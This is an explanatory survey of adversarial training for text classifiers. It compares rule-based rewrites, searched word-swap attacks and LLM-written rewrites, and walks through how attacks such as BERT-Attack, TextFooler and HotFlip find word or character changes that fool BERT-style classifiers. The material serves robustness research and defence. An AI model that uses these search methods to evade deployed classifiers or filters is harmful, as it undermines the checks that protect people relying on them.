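# Adversarial training examples written by large language models, compared with rule-based rewrites and word substitution

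## Adversarial training examples and how they are judged

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. It learns from examples that people have already labelled. A classifier can do well on texts it wasn't trained on and still fail when someone changes a word or two in one of them. A common remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer makes changed versions of the training texts, gives each the same label as its original, and trains the classifier on both the originals and the changed versions.

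The changed versions can come from a fixed rule, an algorithm that looks for damaging word swaps, or a large language model (LLM), a generative model that follows written instructions. An LLM can produce text that reads as if a person wrote it, which the older methods often fail to do, but a classifier does not necessarily gain more from training on such text.

The table below shows a one-line film review and three changed versions of it. All four lines are invented, and the correct label for each is "positive".

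| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Seed text (the original) | A dull plot, but the two leads make it worth watching. |
| Rule-based rewrite | A dull plot, but the two leads maek it worth watching. |
| Searched word swap | A dull plot, but the two leads make it worth observing. |
| LLM rewrite | The story drags, but I'd still see it for the two lead actors. |

The typo comes from a rule that doesn't use the target classifier, the model under attack. Another such rule might use a synonym dictionary to turn "dull" into "boring". The searched swap comes from an algorithm that tries many replacements on the classifier and keeps those that push it towards a wrong answer. The LLM was instructed to keep the opinion and change the wording, and it rewrote the whole sentence.

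A changed input is an adversarial example only if it keeps its correct label and makes the target classifier answer wrongly, so none of the three is one yet. An input that is adversarial for one classifier may not be for another. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give a real example in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Their target was BERT, a model that learns by predicting hidden words from their context, which they had adapted to judge film reviews. It correctly rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but rated it positive when "film" was changed to "films".

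### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form. They worked with images. In notation suited to text, the objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text and $y$ is its correct label. $D$ is the distribution of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $S(x)$ is the set of allowed versions of $x$. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label, and $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, which training adjusts.

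In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed version of each text on which the classifier does worst. In the outer minimization, the developer adjusts the parameters so that even these versions cause little loss. If the worst-case loss is small for every text, no allowed change can make the classifier fail. This guarantee covers only the versions in $S(x)$, so a classifier that withstands every typo may still fail on a paraphrase. Choosing between rules, word swaps and LLM rewrites therefore largely means choosing what to include in $S(x)$.

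The label $y$ stays fixed while $x'$ varies. If some version in the set should have a different label, the objective trains the classifier to mislabel that version.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for text, because there are too many versions to check. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) notes that a text of $N$ words with $M$ possible substitutes for each has $(M+1)^N-1$ changed versions. With five substitutes per word, the eleven-word review in the table would have 362,797,055, and a full-length review has hundreds of words. Attack algorithms search a small part of this space and return the worst version they find. Yoo and Qi's training objective adds the loss on the clean text to the loss on the attacked text, with equal weight.

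Developers also have to decide when to make the examples. Ivgi and Berant (2021) compare two schedules in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*. In the offline schedule, the developer trains a classifier, attacks it once on each training text, and trains a new classifier on the originals plus the results. The examples target the old classifier's weaknesses, which the new one may not share. In the online schedule, the attack runs against the current classifier at every training step, and adversarial examples fill half of each batch. This takes far more computing time. Yoo and Qi used an intermediate schedule, regenerating the examples before each epoch (one full pass through the training data) and by default attacking only a fifth of the training set.

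Plain augmentation is simpler than either schedule. It adds changed copies of the training texts whether or not they make the classifier fail. Ivgi and Berant gave each training text four to eight copies with randomly chosen synonyms, without running any attack. The resulting classifiers were at least as robust as those from the offline schedule and trained about ten times faster. Online adversarial examples did substantially better than offline ones. Unless an experiment also tests a similar number of ordinary changed copies, an improvement after training on LLM rewrites might have nothing to do with the rewrites being adversarial or natural.

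### Why text is harder than images

An attacker can change every pixel in an image by an amount too small for the eye to notice. Mądry and colleagues define the allowed changes by capping how much any pixel can change. The picture looks the same to a person, so the label still applies. Text has no equivalent, because a reader can always see that two different strings of words differ.

Morris and colleagues propose replacing invisibility with four constraints, which concern meaning, grammar, overlap in spelling, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. They use Shakespeare's line about a summer's day as an example. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, "compares thee" breaks the grammar, and "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical enough but would make a reader suspicious because it is plainly not Shakespeare. Each constraint's importance depends on the setting. Someone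 trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs good grammar, while readers of a pirated PDF may know that someone has altered it and not mind.

Replacing a single word can also reverse the correct label. Ivgi and Berant found that TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack, had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review, producing "it proves quite unconvincing as an intense, brooding character study". A classifier that predicts "negative" for this sentence is right, but the attack counts the prediction as a success. Adversarial training would then add the sentence to the training data with the label "positive".

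Sometimes researchers want an edit to change the correct label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews as lightly as possible until the opposite label applied. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the score from 3 stars to 8. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of originals correctly but only 55.7% of the edited reviews. So classifiers can wrongly change their answer after a harmless edit, or wrongly keep it after an edit that reverses the correct label. Adversarial training with careless labelling could fix the first error while making the second worse.

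A rewrite can keep a text's meaning and still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where "why" and "wherefore" mean the same thing but indicate different labels.

A handful of datasets recur in this research:

- IMDB holds 50,000 film reviews, many of them long, with positive or negative labels.
- Rotten Tomatoes (also known as MR) and SST-2 pose the same task on single sentences about films.
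- Yelp polarity does so for customers' reviews of services.
- SNLI and MNLI test natural language inference. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the classifier must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Given "Students are inside of a lecture hall", the hypothesis "Students are indoors" is an entailment.

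### Four measures

Label preservation, or validity, is the share of changed texts to which people give the same label as the original. The direct way to measure it is to show people only the changed text and ask them to label it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, did this with 378 participants and compared their answers with the datasets' labels. Participants matched the dataset label on only 88.78% of the unchanged reviews, so perfect agreement is too strict a standard for changed ones.

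Human judgement is slow and costs money, so most attacks use an automatic measure of whether a change preserves the meaning. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and the attack accepts the change if the two vectors are similar enough, usually by cosine similarity, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Morris and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.98, and tighten a similar limit on individual word swaps, before people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They also advise against asking people whether two texts are "similar", because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even when that word reverses the meaning.

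Naturalness is whether people take a text to be unaltered human writing. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, each participant first saw five altered and five untouched reviews in shuffled order and marked each as "written by a human" or "computer-altered". Participants who marked a review as computer-altered then picked out the words that seemed changed. Separate questions covered grammar and clarity. Morris and colleagues also had people sort real texts from altered ones, but they report the judges' accuracy across both kinds of text. The ideal score is 50%, because it means that people were guessing. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead report the percentage of altered texts that people flagged, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Software can check grammar, which is one part of fluency, but a grammar checker can't detect when a word doesn't suit the style of a text, such as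 "gonna" in a sonnet.

Diversity belongs to a set of examples and not to any one of them. Most scores count repetition:

- Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each text shares with the others in the set.
- Distinct n-gram scores divide the number of different word sequences by the total number.
- The compression ratio divides the size of the whole set by its size after compression. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a high ratio means low diversity.
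- Embedding scores compare meanings instead of wording, through the average distance between the texts' encodings.

Text length distorts many diversity scores, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) concludes that they can't be meaningfully compared between sets whose texts differ in length. This makes it harder to compare the methods, because word substitution keeps the length of the seed text and an LLM rewrite may not. Results also depend on which kind of variety is scored. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), human writing scored clearly higher than LLM-written text for variety of wording (89.15 against 79.60), but only slightly higher for variety of meaning (0.971 against 0.951).

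A set of texts can also be varied because it is full of rubbish. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, deal with this by comparing new texts with a reference set and splitting the difference in two:

$$F \cdot D = \exp\left(-\frac{W}{\kappa}\right)$$

$W$ is the smallest total movement needed to carry the new set onto the reference set in the space of encodings, and $\kappa$ is the average distance between reference texts. Fidelity, $F$, depends only on how far each new text lies from its nearest reference text. Diversity, $D$, falls when the new texts cluster around a few reference texts. Both scores have a maximum of 1. Polished rewrites that all share one style would score well on fidelity and badly on diversity. When Wang and colleagues trained language models on synthetic sets of school mathematics problems, the less diverse sets produced less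 accurate models. This may not hold for adversarial examples, but it is a reason not to judge training text by its polish alone.

Robustness, the last of the four, is how well the retrained classifier keeps its accuracy on a stated kind of changed input. Studies usually report it as either attack success rate or accuracy under attack. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a change that produces a wrong answer. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right both before and after the attack. The invented figures below assume a test set of 100 reviews.

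| Classifier | Correct before attack | Of these, wrong after attack | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 90 | 36 | 36/90 = 40% | 54% |
| Retrained, version A | 88 | 22 | 22/88 = 25% | 66% |
| Retrained, version B | 60 | 12 | 12/60 = 20% | 48% |

Version B has the lowest attack success rate but is also the worst classifier of the three. It gets so many ordinary reviews wrong that the attack has few correct predictions left to change. Reporting only the success rate can hide this.

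Both numbers also depend on the attack. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints on meaning and grammar, its success rate against BERT on Rotten Tomatoes fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, though the classifier had not improved. Accuracy under attack is also an upper bound, because a better search might find more failures. Ivgi and Berant ran two different attacks on every test text and counted the classifier as robust on a text only if both attacks failed.

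A fixed collection of old adversarial examples is an easier test for a classifier than a fresh attack. Yoo and Qi gathered examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT model, so that model's accuracy on them was zero. Their adversarially trained model got more than 70% of them right on IMDB and Yelp. But no attacker had searched for the new model's weak points, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would perform against a fresh attack.

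### Consistency in current models

Much of this research used BERT and models of similar age, which are far weaker than the LLMs of late 2026, but newer models are still sensitive to small changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% under a stricter score, which credits a model with a family only if it answers every variant correctly across repeated tries.

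The stricter score resembles accuracy under attack, since one failed variant loses the point. But it is only indirect evidence about text classifiers, and it mixes sensitivity to variants with inconsistency between tries. Kelly and colleagues also built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers in the test came from misreading images.

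## The case for rules and searched word substitutions

Researchers who use rules and word swaps argue that training examples should take few resources to make, be easy to control and target mistakes the classifier makes. Many also want fluent sentences, and some of the attacks below were designed to produce them. But they consider fluency less important, because a clumsy sentence with the right label can still teach a classifier which changes to ignore.

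Fixed rules cost almost nothing. Searched substitutions are better aimed but take far more computing time.

### Rewriting by fixed rules

Wei and Zou (2019) looked for changes simple enough to suit any text classification task. Their method, Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), makes each new copy of a sentence with one of four operations, picked at random. The table shows the four operations applied to an example from the paper, "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life".

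| Operation | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Swaps *n* random words for random dictionary synonyms | A lamentable, superior human comedy played out on the backward road of life. |
| Random insertion | Puts a synonym of a random word in a random place, *n* times | A sad, superior human comedy played out on funniness the back roads of life. |
| Random swap | Exchanges two random words, *n* times | A sad, superior human comedy played out on roads back the of life. |
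| Random deletion | Removes each word with probability *p* | A sad, superior human out on the roads of life. |

The number of changes to a sentence is $n=\alpha l$, where $l$ is the number of words and $\alpha$ is the share to change. Wei and Zou recommend changing 5% of the words and making 16 copies of each sentence when there are only 500 training examples. For 5,000 or more, they recommend changing 10% and making four copies.

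Wei and Zou tested EDA on five classification tasks with two kinds of neural network that predate BERT. Average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples, but only from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full training sets. They measured these gains on ordinary test texts and didn't attack the resulting classifiers. They also expected little benefit for models such as BERT that have already learned from large amounts of text. Ivgi and Berant provide better evidence that random edits improve robustness, because training on copies with randomly substituted synonyms worked at least as well as training on adversarial examples generated once beforehand.

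Random edits can also make a sentence's label wrong, as when deleting "not" from "not worth watching" reverses the verdict. To check for this, Wei and Zou trained a network without augmentation, fed it original and changed sentences, and plotted its internal representations of them. The changed sentences landed close to their originals. This is weak evidence, since a network that fails to detect a reversed meaning would also place the two sentences close together. In *AEDA*, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) object to deletion because it loses information and can mislead the network. They instead insert random punctuation marks and leave every word in order, which gave better results than EDA on all five of their datasets.

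Rules can also come from the classifier's mistakes. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) starts with texts that a model handles correctly and paraphrases them by machine translation. When a paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the model's answer, the method turns the difference into a general rule, such as replacing "movie" with "film" or "What is" with "What's". An algorithm then picks a small set of rules that preserve meaning, cause many errors and don't overlap much. People review the set and throw out bad rules.

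One target was a simple sentiment classifier trained on Rotten Tomatoes sentences. In new reviews, changing "movie" to "film" made 2% of its correct answers wrong, and changing "is" to "was" made 4% wrong. Across the study, the rules the method found caused three to four times as many mistakes as rules that human experts wrote.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin then took 16 sentiment rules that at least 20 reviewers had accepted, applied them to the training data and retrained the classifier on the old and new texts together. Retraining reduced the classifier's error rate from 12.6% to 3.4% on rule-changed versions of texts that it had originally got right. Its error rate on unchanged texts went from 22.1% to 21.3%, which is within the normal variation between training runs. Because the same rules produced both the training and the test changes, the experiment shows that retraining repairs the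 faults those rules expose, but not whether it repairs any others.

A rule is also quick to review, since one decision covers every sentence it changes. In the same study, experts accepted an average of 17.3 out of 20 rules for sentiment but only 8.7 out of 20 for questions about pictures, so the review is necessary.

CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed from software testing, starts from what a classifier ought to be able to do. The developer lists abilities, such as handling negation, typos or people's names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

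- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a noun produces "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences, all negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as swapping one city's name for another.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint shouldn't make the classifier rate it as more positive.

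In late 2019 the team ran such tests on sentiment models sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT and its variant RoBERTa. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed 3.8% to 10.4% of the answers, depending on the model. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", RoBERTa failed 7.2% of the time and the other four models failed at least 84% of the time.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues present CheckList as a way to test models and don't retrain any on its output. Its templates could also supply training data, because every sentence they generate comes with a label. A developer who used them this way would need to hold out some templates for testing, or the test would mainly measure how well the classifier had memorised them.

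### How BERT-Attack searches for a damaging swap

These rules apply the same procedure to every text, while a word-substitution attack starts a new search for each one. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) divides such attacks into four parts: the goal, the permitted changes, the order of the search, and the constraints that rule out bad results. Many published attacks differ in only one of these parts, so a reader who understands one can easily follow the others.

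Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, use an ordinary copy of BERT to find replacements that fool a classifier, which may itself be an adapted BERT. The attack can't see the classifier's parameters. It can only submit texts and read the score for each label. It then works as follows:

1. **Rank the words.** The algorithm hides one word at a time and records how far the correct label's score falls. Written with probabilities, the importance of word $i$ is $I_i = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with that word hidden. (The paper uses the raw scores from which a classifier calculates its probabilities.)
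2. **Collect replacements.** BERT reads the whole sentence once and lists the likeliest words for each position.
3. **Remove bad candidates.** The algorithm discards function words such as "the". For sentiment tasks it also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT doesn't distinguish them from synonyms.
4. **Swap greedily.** Starting with the most important word, the algorithm tries each candidate on the classifier. If one changes the answer, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the algorithm keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and moves to the next word. It gives up after a set share of the words.

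Step 2 keeps the word visible so that BERT's suggestions stay closer to the original meaning. If the input were "I like the" followed by a gap, "dog" would be as good a guess as "cat". Keeping the word visible also means that BERT has to run only once per text.

The probabilities in this example are invented. The seed text is "The plot drags, but the cast is superb", and the classifier gives the correct label, "positive", a probability of 0.90. The algorithm hides each of the eight words in turn, and the table shows the four that matter.

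| Hidden word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| cast | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| plot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| drags | 0.97 | −0.07 |

The algorithm tries to replace "superb" first. BERT suggests "excellent", "great", "solid" and "terrible", and the antonym filter removes "terrible". The probability of "positive" is 0.93 with "excellent", 0.91 with "great" and 0.64 with "solid". All three are above 0.5, so the answer hasn't changed yet, and the algorithm keeps "solid" because it gives the lowest probability.

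With "solid" already in place, the attack moves on to "cast". "Casting" gives 0.60 and "acting" 0.57, but "ensemble" gives 0.45, which changes the classifier's label to "negative". The attack returns "The plot drags, but the ensemble is solid" after fifteen calls to the classifier. A reader would probably still call this positive, so it can go into the training set with its original label. But the substitutions have weakened the praise, because the search favours words that lower the classifier's positive score, and some of those words also make the text less positive to a person.

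Ranking words by importance makes the attack much more effective. On MNLI, BERT-Attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy to 7.9% when it changed the most important words first, and to 20.2% when it changed words in random order. But the greedy search never revises an earlier choice, so it can miss a pair of swaps that would only work together.

### How the other attacks differ

TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), came out a few months before BERT-Attack. It finds replacements using word vectors instead of a language model. Word vectors are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Ordinary ones put "fast" near "slow" because both appear in similar sentences. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which other researchers adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms and merely related words apart.

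TextFooler ranks words by importance much as BERT-Attack does, but deletes each word instead of masking it. For each important word, it takes up to 50 of the nearest words and keeps those with the same part of speech. It then rejects any swap that falls below a sentence-similarity threshold. If several swaps change the classifier's answer, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.

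Each word has only one vector, even if it has several meanings, so some replacements fit the wrong sense. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler had replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other." They also warn that whether a swap keeps the label correct depends on the task. Changing "kid" to "girl" wouldn't affect a film review's label, but in an inference task, "a kid is running" may follow from the premise when "a girl is running" doesn't.

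Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, also use BERT to suggest replacements, but they hide the original word from it. The new word therefore fits the grammar and context but may mean something quite different. In their example, "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad". BAE relies on a sentence encoder to catch such changes in meaning, with a minimum similarity of 0.8, well below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues needed.

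BAE can also insert a new word next to an important one. One version of BAE changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises". TextFooler changed the same sentence to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". A BERT classifier wrongly labeled both rewrites "negative".

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLARE, which can replace a word, insert one or merge two neighbouring words into one, at any point in the text. A small version of RoBERTa suggests the new words, and each candidate has to be likely enough in its context and leave the sentence similar enough to the original. BERT-Attack chooses which position to attack before trying any replacement there, whereas CLARE scores each possible edit together with its new word.

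One attack can score higher than another simply because it allows worse sentences. In one experiment, CLARE fooled a BERT classifier on 79.1% of texts from AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. Without the requirement that a word be likely in its context, CLARE's success rate rose to 95.7%, but the average number of new grammar errors per text rose from 0.17 to 0.71, and average similarity to the original fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

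HotFlip is older than all of these and needs access to the classifier's parameters. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed it mainly for classifiers that read text one character at a time. Such a classifier receives each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that character. To replace character $a$ with $b$ at position $i$, the attack moves the 1 from one slot to the other. HotFlip estimates the effect on the loss $L$ from its gradient:

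$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Here $x_i^{(a)}$ is the slot for character $a$ at position $i$. One forward and one backward pass through the classifier give the gradient for every slot, and so an estimate for every possible replacement. Trying each replacement in turn would take 13,800 runs for a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet. To make several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the few most promising versions at each step and extends them all. In one news item, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the classifier's answer from "World" to "Science/Technology".

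Roth and colleagues point out that the estimate is only approximate because it treats the loss as nearly linear around the original text and ignores how changes interact, though in practice the search usually succeeds anyway. HotFlip also works less well on whole words. When Ebrahimi and colleagues limited swaps by similarity and part of speech, one or two swaps fooled a word-based sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

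### Attack results from 2019 to 2026

The early papers reported very large drops in accuracy. The table gives results against classifiers that the researchers built by adapting BERT, a 2018 model. GAversary, from 2026, is explained below.

| Attack and year of test | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, 2019 | Rotten Tomatoes | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
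| TextFooler, 2019 | IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| BERT-Attack, 2020 | IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| BERT-Attack, 2020 | Yelp | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| BAE (replace and insert), 2020 | Rotten Tomatoes | 85.3% | 19.2% | not given |
| BAE, 2026 | Rotten Tomatoes | 84.2% | 36.5% | 13.7% |
| GAversary, 2026 | Rotten Tomatoes | 84.2% | 19.5% | 20.7% |

Older networks did even worse. TextFooler brought one convolutional network from 89.2% accuracy on IMDB to zero by changing 3.5% of the words.

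These early results show that BERT classifiers were fragile, but the measured success rates depend heavily on the set-up. Li, Ma and colleagues reported that BERT-Attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 10.6%, a success rate of about 89%. When Li, Zhang and colleagues ran BERT-Attack on a BERT classifier for the same dataset, it succeeded on 63.4% of texts. They used a different sample, with no text longer than 100 words, and other settings may have differed too. Morris and colleagues' results with a stricter TextFooler also suggest that success rates depend on the set-up.

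Newer work suggests that greedy searches miss many errors. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) introduce GAversary, an attack that imitates evolution. It keeps a population of edits, each a list of word replacements for the same text. In every round it favours the lists that bring the classifier closest to an error, combines them in pairs and adds new replacements. Because it doesn't have to commit to the best first swap, it can find combinations that a greedy search would miss.

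In tests by Singh and colleagues, GAversary lowered accuracy more than BAE on both datasets and all three classifiers. Against BERT on AG News, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 81.6% under BAE and to 73.2% under GAversary. But GAversary called the classifier about twice as often and changed many more words. It also has no limits on sentence similarity or part of speech, and several of its outputs replace "the" with "per". Some of its advantage may therefore come from accepting worse text. The researchers didn't retrain any classifier on the adversarial examples, and all three classifiers are small by 2026 standards.

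Running times vary just as much. In Li, Ma and colleagues' comparison, BERT-Attack took 16 seconds for an average IMDB review, TextFooler took 42 seconds, and an earlier genetic algorithm took 43 minutes. GAversary seems far faster than that genetic algorithm, and it took about 5% longer than BAE when attacking BERT.

### Training on the results

Most of the early papers include a small retraining experiment, and all of these found some improvement:

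- After training on TextFooler's examples, BERT's accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on Rotten Tomatoes, and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.
- After training on BERT-Attack's examples, accuracy under BERT-Attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1% on MNLI. Accuracy on unchanged texts slipped from 85.1% to 84.6%.
- After training on CLARE's examples, CLARE's success rate on AG News fell from 79.1% to 61.1%, and its successful attacks had to change 11.2% of the words instead of 6.1%. Accuracy on unchanged texts fell by 0.2 points.

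The retrained classifiers still failed most of the time. In each case, the same attack generated both the training and test examples, which makes an improvement easiest to show.

HotFlip provides a better test of whether targeting the classifier's weaknesses matters, because Ebrahimi and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the same kind of edit. Before adversarial training, HotFlip could fool their character-based AG News classifier 98.2% of the time. Training on character changes found by random trial, without gradients, reduced this to 95.6%. Training on changes chosen with gradients reduced it to 69.3% and also lowered the error rate on unchanged texts from 8.3% to 7.7%. Both sets of training texts consisted of misspelled news, so naturalness can't explain the difference. However, HotFlip was again the test attack, which favours the classifier trained on HotFlip's changes.

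Gradients made this search practical. A developer hardening a classifier can compute them because, unlike an outside attacker, the developer has full access to the model's parameters.

### A2T, a cheaper attack for training

Yoo and Qi applied the same reasoning to word swaps. Their attack, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), follows TextFooler's method but replaces its slowest parts. TextFooler runs the classifier once for every word in the text to find which words matter. A2T runs it once forwards and once backwards, then ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each one's vector.

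TextFooler's sentence encoder can take up to 9 GB of graphics memory. A2T checks similarity with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that needs about a tenth as much. Like TextFooler, A2T takes synonyms from counter-fitted vectors. These synonyms don't depend on the sentence, so A2T can compute them once and store them.

These changes cut the time to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews from 17,268 seconds to 5,988, or about six seconds per review. At that rate, attacking a fifth of the 20,000 IMDB training reviews would still take more than six hours per epoch on the same hardware, although several processors can share the work. Attacking a larger share of the reviews didn't make the classifier more robust.

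They trained BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes, SNLI and a sample of 30,000 Yelp reviews, with one ordinary epoch followed by three adversarial ones. They then attacked the classifiers with A2T and with four attacks not used in training: TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and PSO. PWWS and PSO take their replacements from the dictionaries WordNet and HowNet, respectively. The table shows BERT's results with and without adversarial training. Lower is better in every row but the last.

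| Measure | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T success rate | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler success rate | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE success rate | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS success rate | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
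| PSO success rate | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |
| Accuracy on unchanged texts | 94.0% → 94.5% | 85.4% → 85.6% | 96.3% → 96.7% | 90.3% → 90.2% |

A2T training works well against its own attack. It also helps clearly against the other attacks on IMDB, but much less on the other datasets. Yoo and Qi stress that success rates fell in nearly every case, but many of the falls are tiny. TextFooler still fooled the retrained BERT on nine out of ten correctly classified Rotten Tomatoes sentences. A2T strictly limits which word swaps it accepts, so the training set probably contained few of the looser swaps that TextFooler uses.

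Accuracy on unchanged texts is a stronger point in A2T's favour. Across the two models and four datasets, it rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points in six of eight cases and fell slightly on SNLI for both models. Accuracy on texts from a different source, such as Yelp reviews for a classifier trained on IMDB, also rose in six cases.

Yoo and Qi also tested whether ordinary augmentation would work as well. They trained other classifiers on a similar number of extra texts from two methods that ignore the classifier's errors, one of which translated each text into German and back. On IMDB, these methods reduced A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 29.5% and 33.1%, while A2T training reduced it to 12.7%. So roughly a third to a half of the gain came from more varied text, and the rest from targeting the classifier's weaknesses. On Rotten Tomatoes, the two augmentation methods made almost no difference.

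A second version of the attack, A2T-MLM, provides evidence on whether more natural examples make better training data. It works the same way but takes its replacement words from BERT, as BAE does. These usually fit the sentence better than words from a synonym list, though they may not mean the same as the original word. Training on the resulting examples reduced accuracy on unchanged texts in all eight cases. On SNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.9%.

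Yoo and Qi suspect that some of BERT's replacements changed the correct label. This is plausible, but they didn't have people check the labels. If they are right, the result reflects a failure to preserve labels and is weak evidence of how fluent examples would perform with correct labels.

A2T-MLM was worse than A2T in some respects, but it gave better protection against BAE in seven cases out of eight, probably because both A2T-MLM and BAE get their replacement words from BERT. Training seems to help most when the later attack gets its replacements from the same source as the training examples.

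### Control over what can change

With a fixed synonym list, a developer can write down every permitted version of a text before training starts. The developer can also cap the share of words that may change, forbid changes to names or numbers, and see exactly which edit caused an error. A greedy search with stored synonyms gives the same examples each time it runs on the same classifier, so two teams can repeat each other's tests. Random methods such as EDA and GAversary need a fixed random seed to give the same examples each time.

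With a complete list of permitted swaps, a developer can also try to train against every text the swaps could produce, rather than search for the worst one and perhaps miss it. Yoo and Qi describe earlier methods that calculate a region of the classifier's internal values large enough to hold all of these texts, then train the classifier to give the same answer throughout that region. Free rewriting has no such list, because nobody can enumerate every way to rephrase a review.

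Such a region is only as good as the synonym list that defines it. If the list includes "girl" as a synonym of "kid", training will push the classifier to treat the two words as interchangeable, even on inference tasks where they aren't.

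## The case for prompting a large language model

A synonym list may pair "kid" with "girl", but it doesn't show where the swap is safe. Researchers who favour large language models argue that an LLM can distinguish safe swaps from unsafe ones because it bases each suggestion on the whole text. It has also learned grammar and the names of people, places and products from vast amounts of writing. It can therefore replace a phrase, reorder a sentence or rewrite a whole message, while a word-substitution attack changes only individual words. Supporters expect these broader changes to keep the correct label more often and to expose mistakes that word swaps can't.

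Prompting an LLM is also practical, because a developer can describe a new kind of change in a sentence of plain English, without building a dictionary or a set of word vectors for it. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) add that attacks made this way should grow stronger as LLMs improve.

The methods differ in how much they leave to the LLM. LLM-Attack uses it only to suggest synonyms and leaves the rest to an ordinary search. PromptAttack has it write a complete new sentence. The attacks by Sultana and colleagues use several LLM roles that together revise a text until the classifier misclassifies it. More freedom allows larger changes, but it also gives the LLM more chances to change the text so that its original label is no longer correct.

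### LLM-Attack: asking only for synonyms

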